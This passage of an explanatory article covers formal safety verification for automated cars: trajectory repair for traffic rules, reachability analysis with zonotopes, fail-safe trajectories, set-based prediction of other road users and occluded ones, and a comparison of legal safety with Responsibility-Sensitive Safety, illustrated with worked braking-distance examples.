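The team then installed the program in EDGAR, a Volkswagen Multivan that TUM uses for research, alongside a main planner that contained no formalized traffic rules. In a test at a marked stop line, the car stopped in front of the line and stayed there for about five seconds instead of the required three, because processing the sensor data slowed down planning, monitoring and repair.

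The delay was harmless because the car was already standing still. It would matter more if the car had to start braking, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres during a half-second delay. The program was supposed to update its plan every 0.2 seconds, which is not much longer than the average repair took on the server.

### When the repair fails

The repair failed in a quarter of the priority scenes. Lin and colleagues give three general reasons why repairs fail. Some recordings begin in a state from which no lawful trajectory exists, for instance because the driver is already too close to the intersection to stop. The stricter version of the formula can also exclude a lawful solution. Finally, the over-approximated reachable set can lead to a rule-breaking trajectory, which the monitor then rejects. This last failure is particularly common with the priority rule, because the lanes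 cross at an angle and the set fits the conflict area poorly.

Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) write in *No More Traffic Tickets* that an automated car can fully control its own compliance as long as other road users obey the rules. Recordings that begin in a hopeless state do not contradict this, since a car that had obeyed the rules from the start would not be in that state. The other two causes of failure do limit the method, because a lawful trajectory may exist that the program doesn't find. The published success rates do not show how many failures each cause accounts for.

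A program that reports "no repair" therefore has not proved that the car must break the rule. Lin and colleagues suggest that the car then either switch to a planner that breaks the rules as little as possible or carry out a fail-safe trajectory. They consider a fail-safe mechanism essential whenever repair fails.

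## How does reachability analysis certify that a plan is collision-free?

A fail-safe trajectory protects the car only if it cannot end in a collision. This is hard to check because other road users may do something unexpected, and because potholes, wind and sensor errors keep the ego vehicle from following its plan exactly. Reachability analysis deals with both problems by computing sets of states instead of single states.

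In rule-compliant planning, a reachable set contains the ego vehicle's options, such as all the speeds it could choose. In the collision check, the plan is already fixed, and the ego vehicle's reachable set contains all the ways in which the car might deviate from it. Althoff and Dolan describe the car by an equation, ẋ = f(x, ζ, y, w), which gives the change in the state x from the plan ζ, the disturbances y and the sensor noise w. The reachable set is then

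R = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X<sub>0</sub>, and y(τ) ∈ Y, w(τ) ∈ W at every moment τ up to t }

X<sub>0</sub> contains every state the car may be in at the start, and Y and W contain the possible disturbances and sensor errors. The disturbances and errors can vary in any way over time within their sets, so R also covers gusts that arrive at the worst possible moments.

Simulation cannot replace this calculation. Simulating every combination of the largest and smallest values of n quantities takes 2<sup>n</sup> simulations. Althoff and Dolan's model has 7 state variables, 7 disturbances and 6 noise values, so it would need more than a million. Even these would not cover disturbances that change during the manoeuvre.

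### Errors in one direction

The collision check also uses an over-approximation, a larger set that contains the exact reachable set. If the larger set does not touch any area that another road user could occupy, neither does the exact set, so the plan is safe. If the larger set does touch such an area, the verifier rejects the plan, even though the overlap may lie entirely in the part that the car can never reach.

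Suppose the car could cover a strip of road 2.3 metres wide, and the program computes the width as 2.6 metres. The verifier will reject a 2.5-metre gap, although the car would fit. It will never accept a 2.2-metre gap, provided that Y and W contain all the disturbances and errors.

Althoff and Dolan argue against the simpler method of adding a fixed margin around the planned path, because the car's deviation from the path depends on the manoeuvre. The deviation can exceed a metre in a hard evasive manoeuvre, but a margin that large would stop the car from creeping between parked vehicles, where it hardly deviates.

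### Storing a set as a list of vectors

A program cannot store the infinitely many states in a set one by one, so it needs a compact description of the set's shape. Althoff and Dolan use zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g<sub>1</sub> to g<sub>p</sub>, called generators:

Z = { c + β<sub>1</sub>g<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>p</sub>g<sub>p</sub> : every β between −1 and 1 }

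Suppose a car is at 0 metres, give or take 0.5, and its speed is 15 m/s, give or take 1. The centre is (0, 15) and the generators are (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). If the car holds its speed for one second, its new position is the old position plus the speed. Applying this rule to each vector gives the centre (15, 15) and the generators (0.5, 0) and (1, 1). The car is now between 13.5 and 16.5 metres along the road.

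The generator (1, 1) links speed to position, since a faster car has also travelled further. At 14 m/s, for instance, the car can only be between 13.5 and 14.5 metres. If the program stored separate ranges for position and speed, the set would also include the impossible state of a car at 14 m/s and 16.5 metres.

The program accounts for disturbances by adding generators. If wind can change the car's position by up to 0.1 metres and its speed by up to 0.2 m/s within that second, the program appends (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2), and the position range grows to between 13.4 and 16.6 metres. This is already an over-approximation, because it includes cases where the wind pushes the car forwards while slowing it down.

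These operations only multiply and append vectors, so they are fast. But the list of generators grows with every time step, so the program regularly has to replace many small generators with a few that cover at least the same area. Althoff and Dolan used zonotopes of order 200, which have up to 200 generators per state variable, or 1,400 in total.

### From a vehicle model to occupied road

The bicycle model represents the ego vehicle with its front wheels merged into one and its rear wheels merged into one, and ignores the body's roll and pitch. Its seven state variables are the two position coordinates, speed, heading, turn rate, front-wheel angle, and slip angle (the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel).

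The model also includes the tracking controller, which compares the measured state with the plan and corrects the steering and speed. Because the controller relies on measurements, the calculation includes sensor noise. If the position sensor reads 6 centimetres too far to the left, the controller will steer the car towards a point 6 centimetres too far to the right.

The equations of this model are nonlinear, but the zonotope calculation only works for linear ones. For every interval of 0.01 seconds, the program therefore does the following:

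1. It replaces the equations with a linear approximation around the expected state.
2. It assumes a limit for the error of this approximation by enlarging the error range of the previous interval by a factor of 1.8.
3. It moves the set to the end of the interval, encloses the old and new sets in one shape, and enlarges this shape to allow for curved motion between them, for disturbances and for the assumed error.
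4. It calculates how large the approximation error could actually be within this shape. If this exceeds the assumed limit, the program stops and reports the plan as unsafe.
5. It extracts the possible positions and headings, encloses the positions in a rectangle, and enlarges this by the car's length and width and by an allowance for the uncertain heading.

Step 2 is a guess because the error and the set depend on each other, but step 4 makes the guess harmless. The program could split the set and try again, but the computing time would then be unpredictable.

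The verifier has much less information about other vehicles, such as their tyres or their drivers' intentions, so it uses a simpler model that treats each vehicle as a point with limited acceleration. After t seconds, a vehicle with speed v and maximum acceleration a must be within a circle whose centre is v·t ahead of its starting point and whose radius is ½·a·t². For a car at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², the rearmost point of the circle after two seconds is 4 metres ahead of the starting point. The car needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it could be that far back only by reversing. A second calculation that allows only forward motion gives a minimum of 6.25 metres. Both sets contain every possible position, so the verifier can use their overlap, which is smaller than either. How much it may rule out this way depends on the behaviour it assumes of other drivers.

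### How long can the car wait before braking?

The ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear bumper of another car is 40 metres ahead, measured to within 0.5 metres, and that car is driving at 10 m/s. The other car can brake at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 6 m/s². The ego vehicle may be up to 0.3 metres further along than planned.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance of the car ahead | 10² / (2 × 8) | 6.25 m |
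| Nearest possible position of its rear once it has stopped | 40 − 0.5 + 6.25 | 45.75 m |
| Braking distance of the ego vehicle | 15² / (2 × 6) | 18.75 m |
| Distance the ego vehicle may drive before braking | 45.75 − 0.3 − 18.75 | 26.7 m |
| Time this takes at 15 m/s | 26.7 / 15 | 1.78 s |

The ego vehicle may hold its speed for at most about 1.78 seconds. The car ahead can stop within 1.25 seconds, before the ego vehicle begins to brake, so comparing the two stopping points is enough in this case.

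The verifier would reject a plan to brake after two seconds, because the ego vehicle might need 49.05 metres to stop and only 45.75 metres are certain to be free. A crash would happen only if the car ahead braked almost as hard as it could, which is unlikely, but the certificate has to cover that case.

The limit changes with the uncertainties. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the command must come by 1.48 seconds. If the speed of the car ahead could be anywhere between 9 and 11 m/s, the verifier has to assume 9, and the limit drops to 1.70 seconds.

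In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff use the term time-to-react for the last moment when the car can still leave its plan and avoid a collision. The time-to-comply is the corresponding measure for traffic rules.

### Always keeping a way out

Suppose the main planner outputs a plan to hold 15 m/s for six seconds because it predicts that the car ahead will turn off. The verifier cannot certify the whole plan, but it can certify the first 1.78 seconds followed by full braking. The ego vehicle may therefore start the plan, with braking as its fail-safe trajectory.

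Half a second later, the sensors provide new measurements. If the car ahead is still driving at 10 m/s, it is now 37.5 metres away. The same calculation gives the ego vehicle another 1.61 seconds before it must brake, so the latest moment to brake moves from 1.78 to 2.11 seconds after the start. This moment keeps getting later as long as the car ahead keeps moving, and if that car turns off, the ego vehicle never has to brake for it.

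If the car ahead has braked as hard as it can, it is 36.5 metres away and has slowed to 6 m/s. The calculation now gives 1.28 seconds, which is the same moment as before. The first check already allowed for this worst case, so the old fail-safe trajectory is still valid.

Pek and Althoff use this fact to prove by induction that the car always has a safe trajectory to follow:

- **Start.** The car is standing still. If the safety layer can verify a plan together with a fail-safe trajectory, the car drives off. If not, it stays where it is.
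- **Next cycle.** Assume that the car is following a verified trajectory. If the layer verifies a new one, the car switches to it. If not, the car continues on the old one, including its fail-safe part, which is safe for every behaviour that the first check allowed for.

Since the car is safe at the start, and being safe in one cycle makes it safe in the next, it is safe in every cycle. This holds even if the main planner is poor, though the car will then use its fail-safe trajectories more often. The car can return to normal driving in the middle of a fail-safe trajectory as soon as the layer verifies a new plan.

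The argument requires the safety layer to finish its check in time. Althoff and Dolan make each new plan branch off from the old one at a point the car will not reach until the check is complete. Pek and colleagues also propose storing the current fail-safe trajectory in redundant memory so that the car can still follow it if the computer fails. Manufacturers then do not need a second computer for the safety layer.

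### Why the fail-safe trajectory must end in a safe place

A fail-safe trajectory lasts only a few seconds, so the induction also has to cover what happens after it ends. Suppose the verifier in the example looked only three seconds ahead. The ego vehicle could hold its speed for those three seconds without a collision, since it would travel at most 45.3 metres and the other car's rear would be at least 45.75 metres along. But the ego vehicle would then be driving at 15 m/s with as little as 45 centimetres of free road in front of it.

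In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff require the trajectory to end in an invariably safe set, which contains the states from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. They build this set backwards from a state that is clearly safe, standing still behind another stopped vehicle. Any state from which the car can reach a safe state without a collision is also safe.

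Standing still is safe in the legal sense, even though another driver may rear-end the ego vehicle. The definition includes only positions where the ego vehicle is allowed to stop.

The full backward calculation takes too long for a moving car, so Pek and Althoff compute a smaller set that is guaranteed to lie inside the true one. The approximation has to go in this direction because the verifier uses the set to accept plans. An area that others might occupy may be too large, but a set of safe states may only be too small. Their set contains two kinds of states:

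- The car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, as in rule R-G1.
- The car is far enough away to swerve into the next lane in time, and would have a safe distance to the vehicles there.

The time needed to swerve is √(2d/a) + t<sub>s</sub>, where d is the sideways distance, a is the sideways acceleration and t<sub>s</sub> is the reaction time of the steering. In their later driving tests, Pek and Althoff used a lane width of 3.5 metres, up to 8 m/s² sideways, up to 4 m/s² for braking, and 0.3 seconds of reaction time for both. With these values, swerving takes 1.24 seconds at any speed. The distances to a stationary obstacle are then:

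| Speed | Distance needed to brake | Distance needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 4.6 m | 6.2 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 32.6 m | 18.5 m |

At low speed, a car needs less distance to brake than to swerve, but at high speed it needs less distance to swerve. If the next lane is free, a fast car can therefore follow its intended trajectory for longer before it has to react than if it could only brake. The time needed to compute the set grows linearly with the number of other road users.

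### Finding a fail-safe trajectory in time

Pek and Althoff's program first checks whether full braking alone avoids every area that others might occupy. If it does, the program plans a braking manoeuvre. Otherwise it plans a swerve and calculates how much of the tyres' grip the swerve will use. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and swerving uses 4.8 m/s², then √(8² − 4.8²) = 6.4 m/s² remains for braking. If swerving is also impossible, the car keeps its previous fail-safe trajectory.

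The program first plans the motion along the road, then the sideways motion. Each is a convex optimization problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. The safe distance does not fit directly into such a problem because it grows with the square of the speed. The program therefore replaces the curve with straight segments that never fall below it, which makes the required distance slightly longer than necessary.

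Separating the two motions can cause the program to miss a trajectory that combines braking and steering in a complicated way, which makes the car more cautious but not less safe. The researchers ruled out machine learning for this component because a fail-safe planner must always finish in time and outsiders must be able to audit it.

### Althoff and Dolan's test drives

Althoff and Dolan tested the method in 2014 with a Cadillac SRX from Carnegie Mellon University. The car made a double lane change around an obstacle at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), 14 times on a stretch with potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface.

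They took the limits for position and heading errors from the manufacturer's specifications, using a range that contains 99.7 per cent of measurements if the errors are normally distributed. The limit for the position error, for example, was 6 centimetres in each direction. They set the disturbances from the road surface themselves and left validating them in longer test drives to future work.

The obstacle and two other vehicles existed only in the computer, so a failure could not cause a real crash. The researchers considered three scenarios:

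- The second vehicle was 110 to 120 metres along the road. The program verified that the ego vehicle could pass the obstacle and return to its lane.
- The second vehicle was 25 metres nearer. The program rejected the plan, and the ego vehicle had to follow its previously verified plan and stop behind the obstacle.
- The scene began like the first, but after 5.9 seconds the second vehicle left its lane. The program dropped the assumption that this vehicle would stay in its lane and verified that the ego vehicle could brake to a standstill before the other could reach it.

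The program needed 4.2 seconds on a laptop to verify the manoeuvre, which took 7.5 seconds to drive. The researchers considered this fast enough for planned manoeuvres, because the calculation finishes before the manoeuvre does. But the car travels 31.5 metres during those 4.2 seconds, so it can only switch to a new plan that starts at least that far ahead. If a child steps into the road, the result has to be available within about 0.1 seconds. The researchers planned to store verified emergency manoeuvres in a database for such cases.

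They described this as the first non-trivial formal verification performed while an automated vehicle was operating, but it covered a single manoeuvre at low speed. The set of starting states also came from recordings of all the runs, which a car in traffic would not have.

### A planner that ignored all other traffic

Six years later, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* tested the complete safety layer on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. In one test, the main planner ignored all other road users and would have driven into them, but the car still carried out only safe trajectories.

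Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?* describes the scenarios as real traffic incidents that the researchers recorded in cities and replayed to the program. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, covers a left turn at an intersection, lane changes in dense traffic and pedestrians crossing the road unexpectedly. He reports that the car carried out only safe trajectories, even with planners that ignored other traffic.

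Using a planner that ignored traffic is a severe test because only the safety layer could have been steering the car away from collisions. If the main planner had avoided most collisions by itself, a faulty safety layer might have gone unnoticed. Pek and Althoff took the same approach on a test track, using a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side.

The result matches the theorem, so the test mainly shows that the software implements the method correctly. It cannot show that the assumptions about other drivers hold in every city. As in Lin and colleagues' repair tests, the recorded road users also could not react to the ego vehicle. Althoff said in Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that the layer did not make the car drive any worse in the simulations. Driving quality is separate from safety and depends on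 how often the layer has to intervene.

### Other ways to prove the same thing

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats driving as a game in which one player steers the ego vehicle away from a collision and the other tries to cause one. Solving an equation gives every state a number, whose sign shows whether the first player can still avoid a collision whatever the other player does. The solution also gives the best steering and braking action for each state, which a zonotope calculation for a fixed plan does not.

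Its weakness is that the computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Althoff and Dolan point out. Solvers typically work on a grid. With 50 grid points per variable, a four-variable model has 6.25 million points, and the seven-variable bicycle model has about 780 billion. The method therefore suits small models, or calculations done before the drive.

Deductive proof, the method behind the Isabelle results on safe distances, can cover all speeds and distances at once, so the car does not have to repeat the proof. Althoff and Dolan mention a proof by Loos, Platzer and Nistor for an adaptive cruise control system, which assumes that every vehicle on the road is automated. Althoff and Dolan also note that such proofs need human help, so they cannot be done while the car is driving. Pek and Althoff say that the formulas often have to be adapted to new scenarios.

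Engineers can combine deductive proof with reachability analysis. The safe distances in the invariably safe sets rely on formulas that Rizaldi and colleagues proved, and the car only inserts the current speeds into them.

A third option is to compute the reachable sets in advance. Heß, Althoff and Sattel do this for short manoeuvres with adjustable parameters, and link the manoeuvres in a diagram that shows which can follow which. This saves time during the drive but limits the planner to the prepared manoeuvres.

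### How fast are the programs?

| Work | What the program computed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Dolan, 2014 | Ego vehicle's reachable set for a 7.5-second manoeuvre | 4.2 s |
| Althoff and Dolan, 2014 | Areas that other vehicles could occupy | A few hundredths of a second |
| Pek and Althoff, 2020 | Verification in three driving tests | 13, 23 and 26 ms |
| Pek and Althoff, 2020 | Averages in recorded city traffic | 20.1 ms for the prediction and 16.1 ms for the fail-safe trajectory |

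The researchers also ran the later program on a processor slowed to 1.2 GHz to save energy. Its two average times add up to about 36 milliseconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels roughly half a metre. This is fast enough for a planner that replans 20 times a second.

The times from 2014 and 2020 are not directly comparable, because almost all of the 4.2 seconds in 2014 went into calculating how far the ego vehicle might deviate from its plan. Pek and Althoff note that their method can allow for such deviations with either a fixed safety margin around obstacles or a reachable set for the ego vehicle, but they left both outside the scope of their work. A fixed margin takes almost no computing time, but it brings back the problem of the narrow gap. The 2020 times therefore show that a car's computer can predict other road users and plan a fail-safe trajectory in time, but they do not include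 the full calculation of the car's own deviations.

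## What may the verifier assume about other road users?

When a car approaches on a two-lane road and people are walking along the pavement, the ego vehicle can drive past them only if its verifier rules out some of the things they are physically able to do. Koschi (2021) compares the options in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*. A verifier that allows only for the most likely behaviour will miss the driver who does something unlikely, but if it allows for everything physically possible, the ego vehicle can never pass, because the oncoming car could always swerve into its path. If the two cars pass 1.5 metres apart and the other one can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², the swerve takes about 0.6 seconds.

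Koschi and his supervisor Matthias Althoff chose a middle course. Their prediction covers all behaviour that is both physically possible and allowed by the traffic rules. They published an early version as a free toolbox called SPOT.

### From physical limits to traffic rules

The program starts from physical limits. By default, it assumes motor vehicles accelerate and brake at no more than 8 m/s², cyclists at no more than 3.5 m/s² and pedestrians at no more than 1 m/s². The program then adds legal limits, which Koschi takes from the Vienna Convention.

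The table returns to the earlier example of a car driving at 10 m/s. It shows how far along its lane the car could be after two seconds as the program adds limits one by one.

| Limit added | Possible distance after 2 s |
|---|---|
| Accelerates and brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | 4 to 36 m |
| Does not reverse | 6.25 to 36 m |
| Does not exceed 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 6.25 to 28.4 m |
| Accelerates less at higher speeds, because engine power is limited | 6.25 to 27.4 m |

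The speed cap removes the most. At full acceleration, the car reaches the 15 m/s cap after 0.625 seconds and 7.8 metres, then covers another 20.6 metres in the remaining time. By default, the cap is 20 per cent above the official limit, because many drivers go slightly too fast. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the program allows for 60 km/h.

Other rules limit where a vehicle can go sideways:

- It stays on the road and changes only into lanes with the same direction of travel.
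- It does not turn round within the road, so it cannot reach the area inside its tightest turning circle.
- It does not enter parts of an intersection where others have priority, provided that the map records who has priority.
- It keeps a safe distance from the ego vehicle when it follows it or merges in front of it.

As with the physical limits, the program keeps only the overlap of the resulting areas. If the engineers forget a rule, the predicted area is larger than necessary and the ego vehicle drives more cautiously. If they make a rule stricter than the real one, the area is too small, and a driver who obeys the law could hit the ego vehicle despite the proof.

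The rule on merging matters most in dense traffic. Without it, a car in the next lane could pull in just in front of the ego vehicle at any moment and brake hard, so the ego vehicle could never safely drive beside another car. Suppose both cars can brake equally hard and the ego vehicle, driving at 15 m/s, reacts within one second. A car that merges at the same speed must leave a gap of 15 metres, and one that merges at 20 m/s must leave about 4 metres, because it is pulling away. The program uses the highest speed the other car could have, so it removes only the area where merging would certainly be illegal.

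In an extension, Koschi and Althoff also use the order of the cars. Where overtaking is impossible or forbidden, a car cannot get past the furthest point the car in front could reach, so the program removes everything beyond that point from the car's predicted area.

### When someone breaks a rule

When the program detects a road user breaking an assumption, it drops that assumption for that road user or, if the assumption is a number such as a speed cap, replaces it with a looser one. For example, if the speed limit is 50 km/h and the program assumes a cap of 60, a car doing 70 gets a new cap of 75, which leaves a margin so that the car doesn't exceed the new cap straight away. If a car moves into a lane for oncoming traffic, the program assumes it may use lanes in both directions. If the car leaves the mapped lanes altogether, the program assumes only the physical limit on its acceleration.

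Koschi ran the prediction in a BMW 7 Series on four 17-kilometre drives on public roads in and around Munich in March 2019. The table shows how often the program had to relax a limit.

| Limit | Road users | Relaxed for |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of at most 8 m/s² | Motor vehicles | 0.03% |
| At most 20 per cent above the speed limit | Motor vehicles | 0.21% |
| No reversing | Motor vehicles | 2.01% |
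| Only permitted lanes | Motor vehicles | 2.27% |
| Only permitted lanes | Cyclists | 31.07% |
| Speed of at most 2 m/s | Pedestrians | 5.83% |
| Acceleration of at most 1 m/s² | Pedestrians | 6.91% |

Koschi attributes most of the changes to imprecise measurements and gaps in the map, such as a missing lane for a cyclist, so these figures do not measure how often people broke the rules. The figures for pedestrians are probably more informative, since people start to run at roughly 2 m/s and running is not illegal.

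When the verifier relaxes a limit on other road users, it must treat much more of the road as possibly occupied. If it keeps only the acceleration limit, a cyclist could be up to 16 metres from where he would be at constant speed after three seconds. In one scene, the verifier kept only this limit for a cyclist beside the ego vehicle, and the map did not show that an oncoming car had to give way before turning left. The planner found no new safe trajectory. Koschi reports that such failures were rare, but he computed the trajectories after the drives because the authorities had not yet allowed the car to drive itself on these roads.

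### Pedestrians

A person on the pavement can be in the road within a second or two, so a verifier has to decide when to expect this. Koschi's pedestrian model, which he developed with Pek, Beikirch and Althoff, has several stages:

1. Pedestrians stay on the pavement and use crossings where they have priority.
2. If a pedestrian is walking towards the road and can no longer stop before the kerb, the program expects him to step onto the road but to stop as soon as he can.
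3. If he has gone too far into the road for that, the program expects him to cross it by the shortest route, in a corridor 2 metres wide.

A pedestrian may also use a strip along the edge of the road, one metre wide by default, once the program has detected them stepping onto the road.

In this model, a pedestrian slows down at 0.6 m/s², so a person walking at 1.4 m/s needs about 1.6 metres to stop. In one recording, a pedestrian had just stepped off the kerb at this speed, and the program predicted that he would stop near the edge. Half a second later, he was further into the road and walking at 1.58 m/s, and the program predicted that he would cross.

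The researchers tested the model's physical limits, without the traffic rules, against recordings of 400 pedestrians. Every recorded path stayed inside the predicted area. This supports the limits for people who walk, but the recordings contained no runners. The test did not address whether people obey the assumed rules.

### Road users whom the sensors cannot see

Parked vans, buildings and other cars hide parts of the road, and the program cannot predict a road user it has not detected. It therefore places a phantom road user wherever a lane or pavement crosses the edge of the visible area, if someone there could get in the ego vehicle's way. A phantom car can have any speed from zero up to the speed cap, and the program predicts its motion as it would a real car's.

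Suppose the ego vehicle can see 20 metres into a side street with a limit of 50 km/h. A phantom car travelling at the cap of 60 km/h could arrive in 1.2 seconds. If that car would have priority, the ego vehicle can enter only if it can clear the crossing by then.

In the ego vehicle's own lane, the worst-case phantom is a stationary obstacle just beyond the visible area, so the ego vehicle must always be able to stop within the distance it can see. With the deceleration of 4 m/s² and reaction time of 0.3 seconds from Pek and Althoff's test drives, a car that can see 33 metres may drive at up to about 54 km/h.

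In a simulated intersection where three road users blocked the view, Koschi's program created three moving phantom cars, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. It can discard a phantom that is farther away than another in the same lane, because the nearer one already covers the danger. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) had earlier used a similar method for hidden vehicles. Its planner avoided every collision in three simulated intersection scenarios.

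Phantom vehicles based only on the current view are often impossible. A car at 14 m/s cannot have stayed hidden behind a 5-metre van for a full second, because it would have come out on the other side. Orzechowski and colleagues suggested tracking hidden areas over time to exclude such cases. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) does this by working backwards, keeping a hidden vehicle only if it could have reached its present position without appearing in any earlier view. It then searches for the most dangerous path the vehicle could take. Planners can also predict their own future field of view, which *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes as a way for a car to choose a path that reveals a hidden area earlier.

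Phantom pedestrians appear only where the map shows a place for pedestrians, such as a pavement or a crossing, and they obey the same rules as visible ones. An engineer can add other places, such as a door that opens onto the street. Without such an addition, the prediction does not cover a child who runs out from between two parked cars.

### What counts as safe

Engineers have proposed several definitions of safety for a car that shares the road with people. Passive safety requires only that the car is stationary when a collision happens, so a car that stops suddenly in the fast lane of a motorway satisfies it even if the driver behind cannot avoid hitting the car. Not-at-fault driving also lets the car stop anywhere, as long as it avoids collisions while moving, and does not specify what others may do.

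Legal safety is stricter because it requires the ego vehicle to avoid collisions with everyone who obeys the traffic rules and to stop only where stopping is legal. If a collision happens because someone else seriously violated the rules, the ego vehicle does not count as its cause.

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology that then belonged to Intel, published its own definition in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalizes the duty of care, the principle in the law of civil liability that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS has five rules:

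- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way if others do not give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another one.

The rule about hitting someone from behind leads to a safe distance much like the one in R-G1:

d<sub>min</sub> = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½ a<sub>acc</sub>ρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + ρa<sub>acc</sub>)² / (2 a<sub>min</sub>) − v<sub>f</sub>² / (2 a<sub>max</sub>)

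Here v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a<sub>acc</sub> during the response time and must then brake at a<sub>min</sub> or harder. The front car may brake at up to a<sub>max</sub>. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

R-G1 assumes that the rear car keeps its speed while it reacts, whereas RSS also allows for acceleration during that time. At 30 m/s, R-G1 gives a distance of 11.1 metres. With the same values and an acceleration of up to 3 m/s², RSS gives 14.0 metres.

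### Who has to respond

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both along the road and sideways. Each car must then make a "proper response", which depends on how the danger arose. A car that has come too close to the car in front must brake. A car that has drifted towards a car beside it must stop moving sideways. A car that fails to respond properly is responsible for the resulting accident.

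A car that responds properly may still be heading for a crash because the other driver carries on. RSS then requires it to look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or moving aside, that does not break its obligations to anyone else. The calculation assumes that the other car keeps its current acceleration or braking and does not start to reverse, so the manoeuvre is a best effort and may not prevent the crash.

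Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that no collisions happen on a multi-lane road if all cars respond properly under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), by a separate group, uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, to check part of this result. It proves that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel, but does not cover sideways movement. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, notes that RSS breaks safety down into conditions that a program can check, but does not describe how to drive well.

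In practice, the two definitions differ mainly in what the verifier must compute. To check legal safety, it computes the areas that all other road users could cover and finds a fail-safe trajectory that avoids them. An RSS program compares the ego vehicle with one other car at a time and then applies the strictest limit on acceleration. This takes much less computing and works for a planner that never produces a fail-safe trajectory. However, a legally safe car can choose any manoeuvre that avoids the predicted areas, including a swerve, whereas RSS prescribes the basic response.

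### Who chooses the numbers?

Both definitions depend on numbers that no statute contains. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe choosing these numbers as a trade-off between covering what happens on real roads and being able to drive. If a verifier sets no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, it has to allow for that car stopping instantly. In the example at 30 m/s, this raises the required distance from 14.0 to 56.9 metres. If the limit is too low, the car ahead may brake harder than assumed, and the proof no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values and to allow different ones for wet or icy roads.

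The choice of assumptions is also social. RSS is meant to distinguish assertive driving from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that this distinction depends on what a society accepts. A gap that drivers in one city consider normal may seem reckless to drivers in another.

The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, partly addresses this problem. It lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of others in a set of common situations. When a car follows another, for example, one assumption concerns how hard the car ahead may brake. The standard does not fix the values, so two manufacturers can both follow it and still keep different distances. Its criterion of reasonable foreseeability also differs from the criterion in legal safety. Speeding is illegal but easy to foresee, so a car that assumes everyone keeps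 to the limit may satisfy a strict reading of legal safety and still make an unreasonable assumption.

### Not at fault, but still in a crash

A car verified as legally safe can still kill someone, such as a pedestrian who crosses illegally, because the guarantee covers only crashes that the car causes. People on the road often break the rules, as the recordings of motorway drivers who followed too closely showed. Assuming that they will obey can also make such crashes worse, because the verifier will approve a higher speed past a group of people at the kerb than it would if it allowed for one of them stepping out. The added risk falls on people who have no car body to protect them.

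Traffic law does not support this much trust either. Article 21(1) of the Vienna Convention, as Koschi and his co-authors read it, requires drivers to take precautions to avoid endangering pedestrians, even those who break the rules. Under Dutch law, as described earlier, the owner of a car is usually liable for injuring a cyclist who failed to give way. A manufacturer could therefore prove its car "legally safe" and still lose in court.

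Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car can guarantee to stay out of every accident. A car surrounded by traffic in the middle lane of a motorway can do nothing if another car steers into it. This is true, but it only shows that a verifier must ignore some violations by other road users. It doesn't justify ignoring the possibility that a child at the kerb will step into the road, because slowing down would help in that case.

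A better reply is that engineers can choose which violations to include. The program already allows for moderate speeding, and they can switch off any other rule for any road user. Koschi and his co-authors suggest that software which recognises people's intentions could do this for a child playing at the roadside, so that the verifier accounts in advance for the child running into the road. This answers much of the objection but makes the car more cautious. The guarantee then also depends on the software recognising the right children, which nobody has proved it does.

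Supporters can also argue that the benefit grows with the number of verified cars. Koschi notes that no collisions would occur if every road user adhered to legal safety, and RSS is meant to provide the same guarantee. This would help prevent crashes between cars, but pedestrians and cyclists will never carry a verifier. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* concludes that the technique could drastically reduce accidents, but the evidence comes from recorded scenarios, not accident figures.

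The remaining reply is that the program adapts as soon as someone breaks a rule. This works for lasting violations, such as speeding or driving on the wrong side of the road, because the car is often visible for several seconds and each new plan takes it into account. It works poorly for sudden violations. If a car on a side street runs a red light at 50 km/h, the program drops the priority rule for that car only when it detects the car inside the area the car should have kept clear. Even a program that checked whether the car could still stop would detect the violation only 12 metres before the stop line, less than 0.9 seconds before the car crosses it.

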